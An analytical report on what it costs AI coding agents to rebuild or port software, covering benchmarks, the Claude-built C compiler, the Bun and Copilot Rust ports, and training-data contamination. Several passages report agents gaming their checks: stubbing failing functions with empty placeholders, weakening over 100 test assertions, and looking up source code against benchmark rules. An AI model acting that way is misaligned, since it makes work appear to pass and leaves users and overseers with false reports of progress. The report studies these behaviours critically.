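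According to *NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single verdict on a whole task misses how much of the software works, while a test pass rate can overstate it. One reason is that simple features can have many tests. If 200 tests check variations on a help message and five check the main calculation, a nearly useless copy can score over 97%. Vetto removes tests that repeat one another, to avoid crediting an agent many times for the same behaviour.

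*NL2Repo-Pro* gives agents no original program to run, unlike MirrorCode and ProgramBench. They must build a complete software library, meaning code for other programs to use, from an overview document and a written specification for each feature. The overview arranges the features in layers so that the agent can see which depend on which. The 150 libraries have a median length of 74,000 lines, over eight times the ProgramBench median.

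A practical compromise would be to report the cost of reaching several test pass rates, such as 95%, 99% and 100%, on the same programs. A buyer may accept a doubling of cost between 95% and 99%. If no amount of spending gets a copy from 99% to 100%, the remaining failures are worth checking, because they may come from bad tests.

### What output tests miss

Yang and colleagues note that their tests don't measure speed, memory use or disk space, so a copy could pass and still be orders of magnitude slower than the original. This is plausible because the original programs are all in compiled languages such as Rust, Go and C, which usually run fast, while the agents chose Python, which is usually much slower, in 36% of runs. Testing does sometimes catch very slow copies. Factory couldn't finish grading several of its copies because the tests hung or ran out of time.

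Limits on speed and memory would be fairly easy to add to an acceptance bar. The tester already runs both programs on the same inputs, and could require, for example, that the copy take no more than twice as long as the original. Agents would then have to use tokens on optimisation, which would raise the cost of reproduction by an unknown amount.

The structure of the code is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues compared 207 copies that passed at least 75% of their tests with the originals:

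| Median | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Code files | 15 | 3 |
| Levels of nested folders | 2 | 1 |

Copies by four representative models had 10–29% as many functions (named pieces of code that other code can call) as the originals, and those functions were 8–62% longer on average. Sixty percent of all the copies had three or fewer code files.

Shorter code isn't necessarily worse. Some of these copies lack features, since they can fail up to a quarter of the tests, and Python usually takes fewer lines than C to do the same thing. An original may also contain years of code for old systems that no test exercises. But incompleteness doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Factory's team-built copy of gdal was in C++ like the original and reproduced 90% of the tested behaviour, but it had 115,000 lines, compared with about 600,000 in the part of gdal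 it had to imitate.

Putting everything in a few large files is a more worrying habit. It does no harm during the test, but it makes it harder for maintainers to find the code responsible for a fault and change it without breaking something else. Neither MirrorCode nor ProgramBench requires anyone to modify a copy after the agent submits it, so an agent gains nothing from making later changes easy.

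*SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend their own earlier solutions in a series of steps, and code quality problems accumulate. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard tracks this kind of decline over 196 checkpoints in 36 problems. By its strictest measure, even GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting solved only 16.3% of checkpoints. Repeatedly extending a program is much harder than getting one fixed program right, because the early design has to accommodate changes that the agent didn't know were coming.

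Snorkel AI reports that Astra cost $1.33 per checkpoint at medium effort and $3.87 at very high effort. The strict solve rate rose only from 14.8% to 16.3%, but the score for erosion, a measure of code bloat, fell from 0.70 to 0.56, and the verbosity score fell from 0.23 to 0.16. The two runs used different versions of the harness, so effort may not be the only cause. If effort is the main cause, the cheaper setting would look like better value on a measure that counts only passing tests, despite its messier code.

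## What have reported rebuilds and ports cost?

Outside the benchmarks, the best-documented AI reproductions are a C compiler, the JavaScript system Bun, and the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent. Each used between $20,000 and $165,000 worth of tokens. The jobs differed, as did the standard of the work, and none of these figures includes all the human labour.

### A C compiler built from scratch

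A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors.

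Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the agents what the compiler had to do and specified a few parts of its design. The agents had no internet access, though the model may have memorized compiler code during training. They had many tests and, later in the project, could compare their results with those of GCC, the standard open-source C compiler.

Each agent worked in its own sealed environment. The agents had no manager and usually picked the next most obvious problem. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, which kept other agents off the same task, and then merged its changes into the shared code. A loop then started a new session with no memory of the last one. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, at about $10 each.

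Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave the agents. He looked for good test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and added checks for mistakes he saw the agents make. He also had to keep test runs short, because an agent left alone would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. The $20,000 doesn't include his time.

At first, the work was easy to divide because the test suites contained hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could take a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different open-source program, such as the SQLite database.

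Running the agents in parallel stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, because building it is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' changes. The sixteen agents made about as much progress as one, while all sixteen used tokens.

Carlini used GCC to split up the task. The kernel consists of many source files, which a compiler handles one at a time. In his new test, GCC compiled most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler did the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the new compiler's files, and the agent could narrow the search by giving some of them back to GCC. If one file in 64 is bad, for example, halving the group each time finds it in six builds. Each agent had a different random selection, so the agents could find and fix different bugs in parallel. Some faults appeared only when the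 new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

The cost therefore depended on having a trusted compiler whose output could be mixed with the new compiler's. On a program with no such reference, the same 16 agents might have stayed stuck on one bug at a time, raising both the cost and the elapsed time.

The finished compiler can also build FFmpeg and the PostgreSQL database, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it has serious gaps. To start up on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, Linux needs a small piece of code in an old 16-bit format. The compiler's version of this code is over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC instead. The compiler's own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, still have bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.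 Even with all its optimisations switched on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations switched off.

Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes often broke things that already worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The $20,000 paid for a compiler that needs some help from GCC to build Linux. Opus 4.6 might not have been able to produce a full replacement for GCC at any price.

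### Bun, ported all at once

The agents that ported Bun could follow its original source, 1,448 files written in the Zig language. Sumner wanted to move to Rust because many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from mistakes in managing memory, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that contains such mistakes.

He began with a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust and a table describing how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors, and a fourth fixed them. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, all 780,000 lines would take ten hours, so they must have spent most of the 11 days making the code work.

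None of the code worked at first. Sumner had split the program into about 100 parts that could be compiled separately, and sorting out the dependencies between them revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. When he told the agents to get everything to compile, some replaced the failing functions with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and within hours the agents stopped writing such workarounds.

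The errors were easy to divide among 64 agents, as most of the compiler tests had been. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By the time it was merged, the new version passed every test on Linux, macOS and Windows, including more than 60,000 on Linux. The team hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

The 19 regressions that the tests missed came mostly from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, a check that something is true, but Rust omits one kind of assertion from the version shipped to users. One such assertion contained code that a feature for updating web pages during development needed, so the feature broke in the shipped version but still worked in the version for testing.

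In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed, but a test would find the fault only if it used that many files.

The main purpose of the port was also disputed. Rust allows programmers to mark code as "unsafe", which lifts some of the compiler's restrictions on memory use. About 4% of the new code is marked this way. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz's outside analysis of the port's history, puts the number of unsafe sites still to be dealt with in the port's last phase at over 14,000. The day after the merge, someone filed a complaint that the code failed even basic checks with Miri, a tool that looks for violations of Rust's rules. Bun's team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code.

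The port still seems to have made Bun more reliable. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In one test, 2,000 repeated builds used 6,745 megabytes of memory before the port and 609 afterward. Much of that reduction came from the team's later search for leaks, and the $165,000 doesn't include the cost of that search.

Julien Danjou, who ported a much smaller tool to Rust one command at a time, objects to accepting so much code at once. He argues that a human can't review a million lines, and that the tests can pass while "you still have no idea what you merged". Sumner did read a lot of the code next to the original, but he was mostly checking that the reviewing agents were catching errors. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the change. That is better evidence that the port works than the tests alone,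 although one program uses only some of Bun's features.

### The Copilot runtime, ported piece by piece

GitHub gradually migrated its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust, according to the company's account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). The runtime is the harness that manages sessions, tools and calls to language models for Copilot's command-line tool and several code editors. The TypeScript version needed a large JavaScript system to run, and the team wanted a version that other programs could embed directly.

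Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led the port. It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). According to Engineer's Codex, each pull request replaced one component, and GitHub shipped 135 releases during the port. To be accepted, the changes therefore had to keep the product working throughout.

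Sumner had rejected a gradual port for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub had to build that code and keep two languages working together for months. In return, any fault that reached users would come from a fairly small change, and the team could keep adding features. A gradual port can therefore be the better choice for a company with customers, even if it takes longer and uses more tokens than a port done all at once.

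GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime to Rust used about $120,000 in tokens. GitHub promoted it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, a description Milan Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls "true in a narrow sense". The engineer, Toub, drove the port, but his teammates reviewed the work and built the code that lets programs in other languages use the runtime.

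Their time could easily have cost more than Toub's. At $150 an hour, his roughly three weeks of work would cost $18,000. The pull requests averaged at least 6,250 lines of new code each, and Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would have taken 1,600 hours and cost $240,000, twice as much as the tokens. The port was cheap partly because the team accepted code that no one had read in full.

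The software also changed during the port. *Making the migration affordable* (Mark Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's remark that the rest of the team continued to "greatly expand the runtime's capabilities and reach". Some of the 800,000 lines may implement features that didn't exist when the port began, and those lines would not count as reproduction. In early October, embedding the runtime directly in other programs was still optional. This was the fastest mode in GitHub's own benchmarks, at 6 to 21 times the speed of the old version.

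Arie van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a goal from a Microsoft job advertisement: "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." Bun's agents produced code at about twice that rate before the merge. GitHub's port produced about 240,000 lines per calendar month, but over a million per month of Toub's own time.

Van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in months. He means the old systems that governments and banks depend on. Bun and the Copilot runtime are weak evidence against him, because both are recent programs with extensive automated tests, and the engineers who ported them could ask the people who wrote them. An old payroll system may have no such tests and nobody left to ask, so someone would have to pay to find out what it does before an agent could copy it.

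### Passing the tests and handling real requests

Anthropic's Messages API is the interface through which customers' programs and the company's own apps send requests to Claude. Its traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the company moved the API from Python to Rust to save processing power. Claude wrote a first version of the main part in about a week.

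That version passed about 98% of the tests. But when Anthropic ran the old and new versions on inputs from production, their outputs matched only about a quarter of the time.

A single difference that affects most requests could cause a gap that large, even if only one test covers that feature. Small errors can also add up, because a real request may use many features at once. If each request depended on 69 separate behaviours and the copy had an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, only about 25% of requests would match. Developers also write tests for the cases they think of, which can leave out undocumented quirks that customers rely on.

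Anthropic also found more than 100 weakened test assertions, which had become easier to pass. This is a particular risk when the tests also have to be translated into another language. Sumner avoided it because he could reuse Bun's tests unchanged. For projects that must convert their tests, Anthropic's *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (2026), a guide for customers, recommends running the converted tests on the original program, where they should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, where they should fail.

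Anthropic used its old API as the reference program, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences between it and the Rust version. The first version took a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that getting the code ready for customers took months of testing and human review. The new version uses about 70% less processor time per request.

Other developers found similar problems on smaller projects. One, who writes as vjeux, asked Claude to port a Pokémon program to Rust line by line. Claude at first produced thousands of lines that compiled, but it had taken shortcuts. Two files each compiled separately but didn't work together, because Claude had defined a Pokémon move differently in each.

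Strictly comparing the new version's output with the original's from the start can prevent much of this. Willison's link blog for 23 February 2026 quotes the developer who ported part of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird web browser, from C++ to Rust. He required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output at each stage of processing. The port took two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines, with no test regressions. The parts he chose were well suited to this method because they were fairly self-contained and each produced output that a program could compare. He also decided what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

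### Dollars per line

Dividing each reported cost by the number of lines gives a rough way to compare the projects.

| Project | Standard reached | Reported cost | Time | Lines | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | All but one of 2,001 tests | $251 | 14 hours | 16,000 in the original | 1.6 cents |
| Copilot runtime | In use in GitHub's product | $120,000 | 14.5 weeks | 800,000 new | 15 cents |
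| C compiler | Builds Linux, with some help from GCC | $20,000 | 2 weeks | 100,000 new | 20 cents |
| Bun | All of Bun's own tests | $165,000 | 11 days | 780,000 new | 21 cents |
| Bun | All of Bun's own tests | $165,000 | 11 days | 535,000 replaced | 31 cents |

These figures don't form a trend. In order of publication, the compiler cost 20 cents a line, gotree 1.6 cents, Bun 21 cents and the Copilot runtime 15 cents. Comparing only the compiler and the Copilot runtime would suggest that costs fell by a quarter in seven months, while comparing only gotree and Bun would suggest that they rose thirteenfold.

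Neither comparison means much, because the projects had different starting materials and acceptance bars. They also used different models at different token prices.

Lines of code are also a poor unit. The new version of Bun has 46% more lines than the old one, partly because of differences between the two languages, and perhaps partly because Sumner's count of the Zig code leaves out comments. If the agents had written twice as many lines for the same money, the cost per new line would have halved, although the program would have been no better. Dividing the cost by the number of lines replaced avoids rewarding long-winded code, but this isn't possible for the C compiler, which didn't replace any particular program.

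Adding the missing labour can change which project looks most expensive. At $150 an hour, Sumner's supervision raises Bun's cost from 21 to 23 cents per new line, and Toub's three weeks raise the Copilot runtime's cost from 15 to 17 cents. Carlini doesn't give his hours, but if he spent two full working weeks on the compiler, his time would add $12,000 and raise its cost from 20 to 32 cents per new line, making it the most expensive of the three.

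Labour can cost more than tokens when people direct the agents more closely. Two full-time weeks on LibJS would cost $12,000, or 48 cents a line, excluding tokens. Engineer's Codex mentions that a core team of six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks. At the same wage, their time would cost $432,000, more than the token bills for Bun and the Copilot runtime combined. Counting only tokens would understate the Shop app's cost because its engineers did much of the work.

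Even a token count can be incomplete. Anthropic's migration guide describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Anthropic Labs group, ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The guide reports 27 million tokens for "the main portion" of the port. Even if all of them were output tokens at the launch price of Claude Fable 5, they would cost $1,350, or less than a cent per line. But the count works out to about 164 tokens per line, while Bun's port used about 8,400 per line, not counting cached text. Some of this difference may be real, because Krieger used a smaller model for much of the writing and his compiler could check a piece of code in seconds. The rest is probably tokens that the count leaves out.

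Krieger ran the whole port three times, discarding the first two results and improving the instructions after each. His main test was a set of seven realistic scenarios. He then had Claude write a larger set of tests and run them on four nights in a row, fixing what broke. The full job must therefore have taken longer than a weekend, and a fair cost estimate would include the discarded runs and the four nights. The next team would probably need to do similar work, because much of the value of the early runs was in finding out which instructions worked.

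### Which projects get published

Anthropic's guide mentions that individual developers at the company ported ten code packages in a month, but it describes only Krieger's tool and Bun in detail. It doesn't say how many other ports the developers started and abandoned. Abandoning a port has also become easier, since the worst case is now that "you delete the branch and try again", according to the guide.

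Suppose ten companies each attempt a port that costs $100,000 to complete. Six succeed and publish the cost, while four give up after spending $50,000 each and publish nothing. The published average is $100,000, but the ten companies have spent $800,000 on six working ports, or about $133,000 per port. A company planning its own port should budget for the higher figure and allow for the chance that the port fails.

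Bun's port could have been one of the missing cases. Sumner set aside a week to try the new model and didn't expect it to work. He decided to go ahead a few days in, when most of the tests were starting to pass. If they had kept failing, he might have dropped the experiment after spending tens of thousands of dollars on tokens, and he would have had less reason to write about it.

Selective reporting can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. If an attempt always costs $100,000 but the share that succeed rises from 20% to 80%, the expected cost of a success falls from $500,000 to $125,000. The published cost of successful projects stays at $100,000, so it doesn't reflect this fourfold improvement.

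All three large projects in the table also come from companies that sell the tools they used. Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic and used Claude, and Toub works for Microsoft and used Copilot. Their employers benefit if other companies try the same thing. Sumner discloses this at the top of his post. That doesn't make the numbers false, and some of the most useful evidence against the projects comes from the people who ran them. Carlini lists the compiler's faults in detail and published its code for others to test, and Sumner explains several of Bun's regressions line by line.

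The bigger problem is that an outsider might not get the same result for the same money. Few customers have all of Sumner's advantages. He had created Bun, used the model before its release, and worked for the company that made it. Gergely Orosz notes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls made the model, Fable, unavailable for a time. During that period, anyone who wanted to check the cost of the port by repeating it would have had to wait or use a different model.

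## How much do the results owe to public code in the training data?

Anyone who repeated these projects with the same model would also benefit from what the model learned about the target in training. Most of the targets are public, and the median ProgramBench program was 7.9 years old when Yang and colleagues collected the set. Language models train on huge amounts of public code, so they have probably seen most of these programs, a problem called contamination. This very likely helps agents reproduce them, but the experiments so far measure its effect only on test scores, if at all, and none estimates its effect on cost in dollars.

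### Four ways training data can lower the cost

Public code in the training data most obviously helps an agent when the agent can recall the target's source code word for word. An agent that can write out a working module from memory doesn't have to explore the original program, plan the module or debug it, so it uses far fewer tokens.

A model is unlikely to recite an entire program, though. If it had a 99.9% chance of recalling each token correctly, it would get through 1,000 tokens without a mistake about 37% of the time, and through 100,000 tokens practically never. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores changed little with ten copies or fewer, but rose sharply at around 100 copies. The gain disappeared when the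 researchers reworded the problems, changed the numbers, or made the models' output more random.

Those models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run coding agents. An agent can also recall a program in pieces and use the compiler and tests to correct its mistakes, so even if it can't recite the whole program, what it remembers could still reduce the cost of reproducing it.

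An agent may also recall the target's design in outline. An agent that remembers none of a database's code might still know which parts the database needs and how they fit together. Knowing this helps the agent avoid false starts, which waste a lot of work in a large program, and it helps in any programming language.

Related programs, manuals and tests in the training data help too. A model trained on thousands of forum answers about a popular tool can predict what many of its options do before running it, so it needs fewer tokens to explore the tool. Some of the held-out tests are public, so a model may have been trained on them. The agents that wrote ProgramBench's tests also gathered existing ones from each project, and Epoch AI took some of MirrorCode's tests from the original programs' suites.

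Finally, AI developers can train a model directly on reproduction tasks. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) turned public code projects into 1,648 such tasks and trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on recorded attempts. The average share of ProgramBench tests the model passed rose from 34.87% to 42.84%. It must have learned something about reproducing programs in general, because the training tasks excluded projects that existing benchmarks use. Training like this lowers the cost of reproducing programs the model has never seen, but it may help much less with other kinds of software work.

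Most of that gain disappeared with a more elaborate harness, which makes the agent explore the original program first and then alternate between writing and reviewing. With this harness, the trained model scored 56.25% and the untrained one 55.71%. The training may mostly have taught the model to work in ways that a good harness enforces anyway.

Memorization can also raise the cost. If a model has memorized a different version of the program, the agent may write the wrong behaviour and then have to find and fix it.

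### MirrorCode's memorisation screen

Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for evidence that models had memorised them. Agents reimplemented several programs that passed the screen and failed on some that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, though it can't rule out that memorisation contributed.

The successes are better evidence than the failures. They suggest that an agent can reproduce a program without the kind of recall that the screen detects. The failures show only that recall isn't enough on its own, which could be true even if recall helped a lot.

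Program size and difficulty complicate the comparison. Famous programs are more likely to be memorised, because copies of their code appear in many places, and they also tend to be large. Suppose an agent solves 8 of 10 small programs that pass the screen and 3 of 10 large, memorised ones. Without memory, it would have solved only 1 of the large programs. Memory tripled its successes on large programs, but looks useless or even harmful because the agent solved 80% of the programs that passed the screen and only 30% of the memorised ones. A fair test would compare memorised and unmemorised programs of similar size and difficulty, but a benchmark with 25 targets can't supply many such pairs.

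An agent's success on a program doesn't show how much it would have spent without remembering public code. Without any memory of gotree's code, Opus 4.7 might have reproduced the program equally well but spent $500 instead of $251.

A screen can also miss memorised code. One common method gives a model the beginning of some code from its training data and checks how closely the continuation matches the original text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how much this method misses. They gave open models the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. They then compared the model's version with the original by matching the text and by running both functions on the same inputs.

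The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if the model's version looked different from the original but behaved the same on at least 80% of inputs, and if a closely related model without the same training failed on that function. The second condition helps exclude functions that the model could have worked out because there is an obvious way to write them. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met both conditions. Text matching missed over 90% of the functions that the researchers found by running the code, so a program could pass a text-based screen even though the model remembers some of its logic.

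The low percentages support Epoch AI's view. If a model has memorised only 3% of a program's functions, memory of this kind can't save much work. But the largest model that Meeus and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and it memorised 20–70% more than a 7-billion-parameter version. Memorisation was also more common for functions that had many similar ones in the training data, so the rates could be considerably higher when a leading model reproduces a famous program.

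### Forcing a change of language

For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues tried to block word-for-word recall by making agents write each copy in a different language from the original. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 scored noticeably lower, the three GPT models each scored 4.2% higher, and the other models' scores hardly changed.

If the models had mainly been reciting source code, all of their scores should have fallen when they were required to use a different language from the original. Not all of them did, which is some evidence against recitation. That evidence is limited because agents used a different language in half of their runs even without the rule, so it affected only the other half. If blocking recall had lowered the score by 10 points in each affected run, the average would have fallen by only 5.

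The rule also changed how well the language suited the task. Python's share of the runs rose from 36% to 51%, and the GPT models may simply be better at writing whole programs in Python. The Opus models may have lost access to remembered code or had to give up a suitable language. We can't tell from the scores which of these explanations is right. Even when the language changes, a model can still translate code it remembers or reuse the program's design.

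A better experiment would have agents write both famous and obscure programs, each in its original language and in another one. If agents rely on recalled source code, switching languages should hurt their performance more on the famous programs.

When Yang and colleagues instead allowed internet access, AI judges flagged 20–36% of the runs by three stronger models for cheating, mostly for looking up the source code.

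### Targets that models are less likely to know

Epoch AI keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private, including two of the 15 on its leaderboard. This makes it harder for AI developers to train on those tasks, deliberately or by accident. But keeping the choice of program secret doesn't remove its code from the training data. If a private target is open source, a model may have learned its code as well as any public target's. Two programs are too few to tell whether agents do worse on private targets than on the other 13.

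Another safeguard is to have models write in little-used languages. MirrorCode's leaderboard uses Ada, since a model has seen much less Ada than Go to copy from. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using MoonBit, a new language with little public code. In its 22 tasks, agents must build systems such as a C parser and a zip file decoder from official specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15, so strong agents can build such systems without many examples in the same language.

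The agents may still have had plenty of help, since programmers have written these systems many times in other languages, and the agents were allowed to search the web. Using a rare language also adds to the cost, because the agent has to learn it during the run. That added cost will probably fall as more code in the language appears online, even if agents get no better at designing software. Zhang and colleagues plan to publish their agents' outputs, so future models could train on finished MoonBit solutions to the same 22 tasks.

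Closed company code is less likely to be in the training data, but outsiders can't rerun a test on code they can't access. Closed code may also enter the data later. Meeus and colleagues note that training data increasingly comes from users' coding sessions, so a company's engineers could expose its code to a model by using a coding agent.

Most of the published company projects are also ports, where contamination matters less. Bun's agents could read the original Zig code, so remembering it would have saved them little work. Memory can help an agent much more when it has to work out a program's behaviour without the source code.

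The best protection against memorisation is to test a model on programs written after its training data was collected. These programs tend to resemble older ones, so the model may still know their general design. The next model may also train on them. Testers would then need new programs, and a lower cost might mean only that the new ones are easier to reproduce. Testers could avoid this problem by running an old and a new model on the same program, if it was written after both were trained and the old model is still available.

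### The dispute over the "clean-room" compiler

Carlini called his agents' C compiler a "clean-room implementation", meaning that the agents had no internet access while writing it. The term usually has a stricter meaning. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, gives the example of Compaq's 1982 copy of the IBM BIOS, the basic software that starts a PC. One team studied IBM's version and wrote a specification, and a separate team built a new version from that specification alone.

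In *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, Edwards (2026) finds Carlini's "clean-room" label somewhat misleading because the model had almost certainly trained on GCC and Clang, another open-source C compiler. Clean-room traditionally means that the people writing the new code have never seen the original.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and the Clang compiler built on it, examined the new compiler's source code and history. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) describes the compiler's design as "LLVM-like". Its internal representation of programs shares several concepts with LLVM's, including an instruction called GetElementPtr, and most of the basic architecture appeared in the first major commit. Lattner writes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and that he sees "nothing novel" in the result. He doesn't object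 to this, since he learned from GCC himself while building Clang.

Derek Jones, who has written several industrial compilers, also suspected copying at first because the code was so well organised. He searched the web for a selection of its comments and found no matches, as he reports in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). That is evidence against word-for-word copying, but Lattner's claim is about translation, and a translated program could easily have new comments. Jones also found that the compiler accepts many invalid programs, and thinks this may be because the training data consists mostly of code that compiles.

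The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argues that the compiler's poor assembler counts against the idea that Claude was retrieving stored code. Public assemblers exist, and writing one is fairly mechanical, so a model that could reproduce its training data should have had little trouble. This is a reasonable argument against wholesale copying from memory, but it doesn't rule out that Claude recalled code for some parts of the compiler and not others.

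He also used a stricter procedure to write an emulator for the Z80, a processor used in many 1980s home computers. One Claude session collected technical documents from the internet. He deleted that session and had a new one write the emulator from the documents, without internet access. The new session took 20 or 30 minutes, and the resulting 1,200 lines of C passed two demanding test programs. Other AI sessions then searched for signs of copying from existing emulators and found none.

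The model keeps what it learned in training even when a new session clears what the agent has just read. He suggests repeating the experiment without any documents to see how much the model already knows, but he hasn't done so. The difference in tokens used between the two runs would show how much the documents save, and a small difference would suggest the model already knew most of their contents.

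A dispute about the Python library chardet, described by Willison, shows why code similarity can't settle how much the cost of a rewrite depends on training data. The library's maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had Claude rewrite it from an empty folder so that he could release it under a different licence. A plagiarism detector found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous release, whereas other releases were often 80–93% similar. But Claude had very likely trained on chardet, and it looked at one of the old files during the work. The low similarity is good evidence that the new code isn't a copy, but little evidence of how much work Claude saved by already knowing how such a library operates.

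Carlini also gave the compiler task to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5's version passed large test suites but couldn't build any large project, and Opus 4.6's version could build Linux. GCC has been public for decades, so all of these models had probably trained on it, and that exposure alone can't explain the improvement. Better recall might explain some of it, because Schaeffer et al. and Meeus et al. both found that larger models memorise more from the same data.

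### When memory is part of the capability

Whether to count what a model remembers from its training data depends on what the cost estimate is for. A company that wants its own version of SQLite doesn't care whether the model remembers SQLite's design or works it out during the run. If the estimate is meant to measure the cost of reproducing known software, memory is part of the capability, and a test that removed it would overestimate that cost.

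If the cost of reproducing a program is meant to predict the cost of building new software, a model's memory of the original program biases the estimate, because new software has no existing source code or test suite to remember. General programming knowledge should still count, because it also makes new software cheaper to build. A new payroll system, for example, needs a database, a login page and a way to handle dates, and a model that has seen thousands of these can build them more cheaply. Training on reproduction tasks is harder to classify, because it should help with reproducing any program but may help little when someone still has to decide what the program should do.

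A bias of constant size would have little effect on a forecast of how fast costs fall. If memorized code always halved the cost, for example, the measured rate of decline would still be correct. The rate is distorted when the effect of memorization changes from one model to the next.

Suppose it costs $1,000 in year 0 to reproduce a well-known public program, and the same to reproduce a comparable new program that is not in any model's training data. Each year, testers choose another new program of the same difficulty. Better models cut both costs by 20% a year. In year 2, a new model has memorised the public program, which halves the cost of reproducing it from then on.

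| Year | Cost of a new program | Cost of the public program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $800 | $800 |
| 2 | $640 | $320 |
| 3 | $512 | $256 |

A forecaster who knows only the public program's costs in years 0 and 3 would calculate a decline of about 36% a year and predict a cost of $66 in year 6. The actual cost would be $131, because memorising the program can halve the cost only once. Reproducing a new program would cost $262, four times the forecast.

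The sudden drop in year 2 is easy to spot in yearly figures for a single program, but an average over several programs can hide it. Suppose a benchmark has four programs that each cost $1,000 to reproduce, and agents don't improve. Each year's model memorises one more of the four, which halves the cost of reproducing it. The average falls from $1,000 to $875, $750, $625 and then $500, which looks like steady progress. The decline stops once the models have memorised all four, and a new program still costs $1,000 to reproduce.

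## Are the cost and the time falling, and how fast?

Costs can appear to fall because of memorised code or because the job changed between two measurements. Measuring a trend requires the same target program, the same acceptance criteria and results from at least two dates. The big ports, Bun and the Copilot runtime, don't show a trend because each has a cost from only one date.

One run at each of two dates isn't enough to show how fast the cost is falling. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes Epoch AI's finding that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 per run. The two models belong to the same generation, so this fourfold spread comes from differences between models, languages and runs. A forecaster who compared a $400 run with a $100 run from six months later would see a fourfold fall even if nothing had improved.

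### The C compiler crossed a threshold

Carlini gave the same C compiler task to the whole Claude 4 series, so there are attempts from several dates. But he gives a price only for the attempt by Opus 4.6, the first model whose compiler could build Linux. That attempt cost just under $20,000 and used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens.

For the full task, even the missing prices wouldn't give a trend. Opus 4.5 had practically no chance of producing a compiler that builds Linux, so its expected cost was effectively infinite, and the drop from there to $20,000 has no annual rate. The drop shows only when the task became possible.

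With a lower threshold for success, such as a 99% pass rate, the same experiment would have produced a price series. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could both pass large test suites, so the cost of reaching that threshold could have been compared between them.

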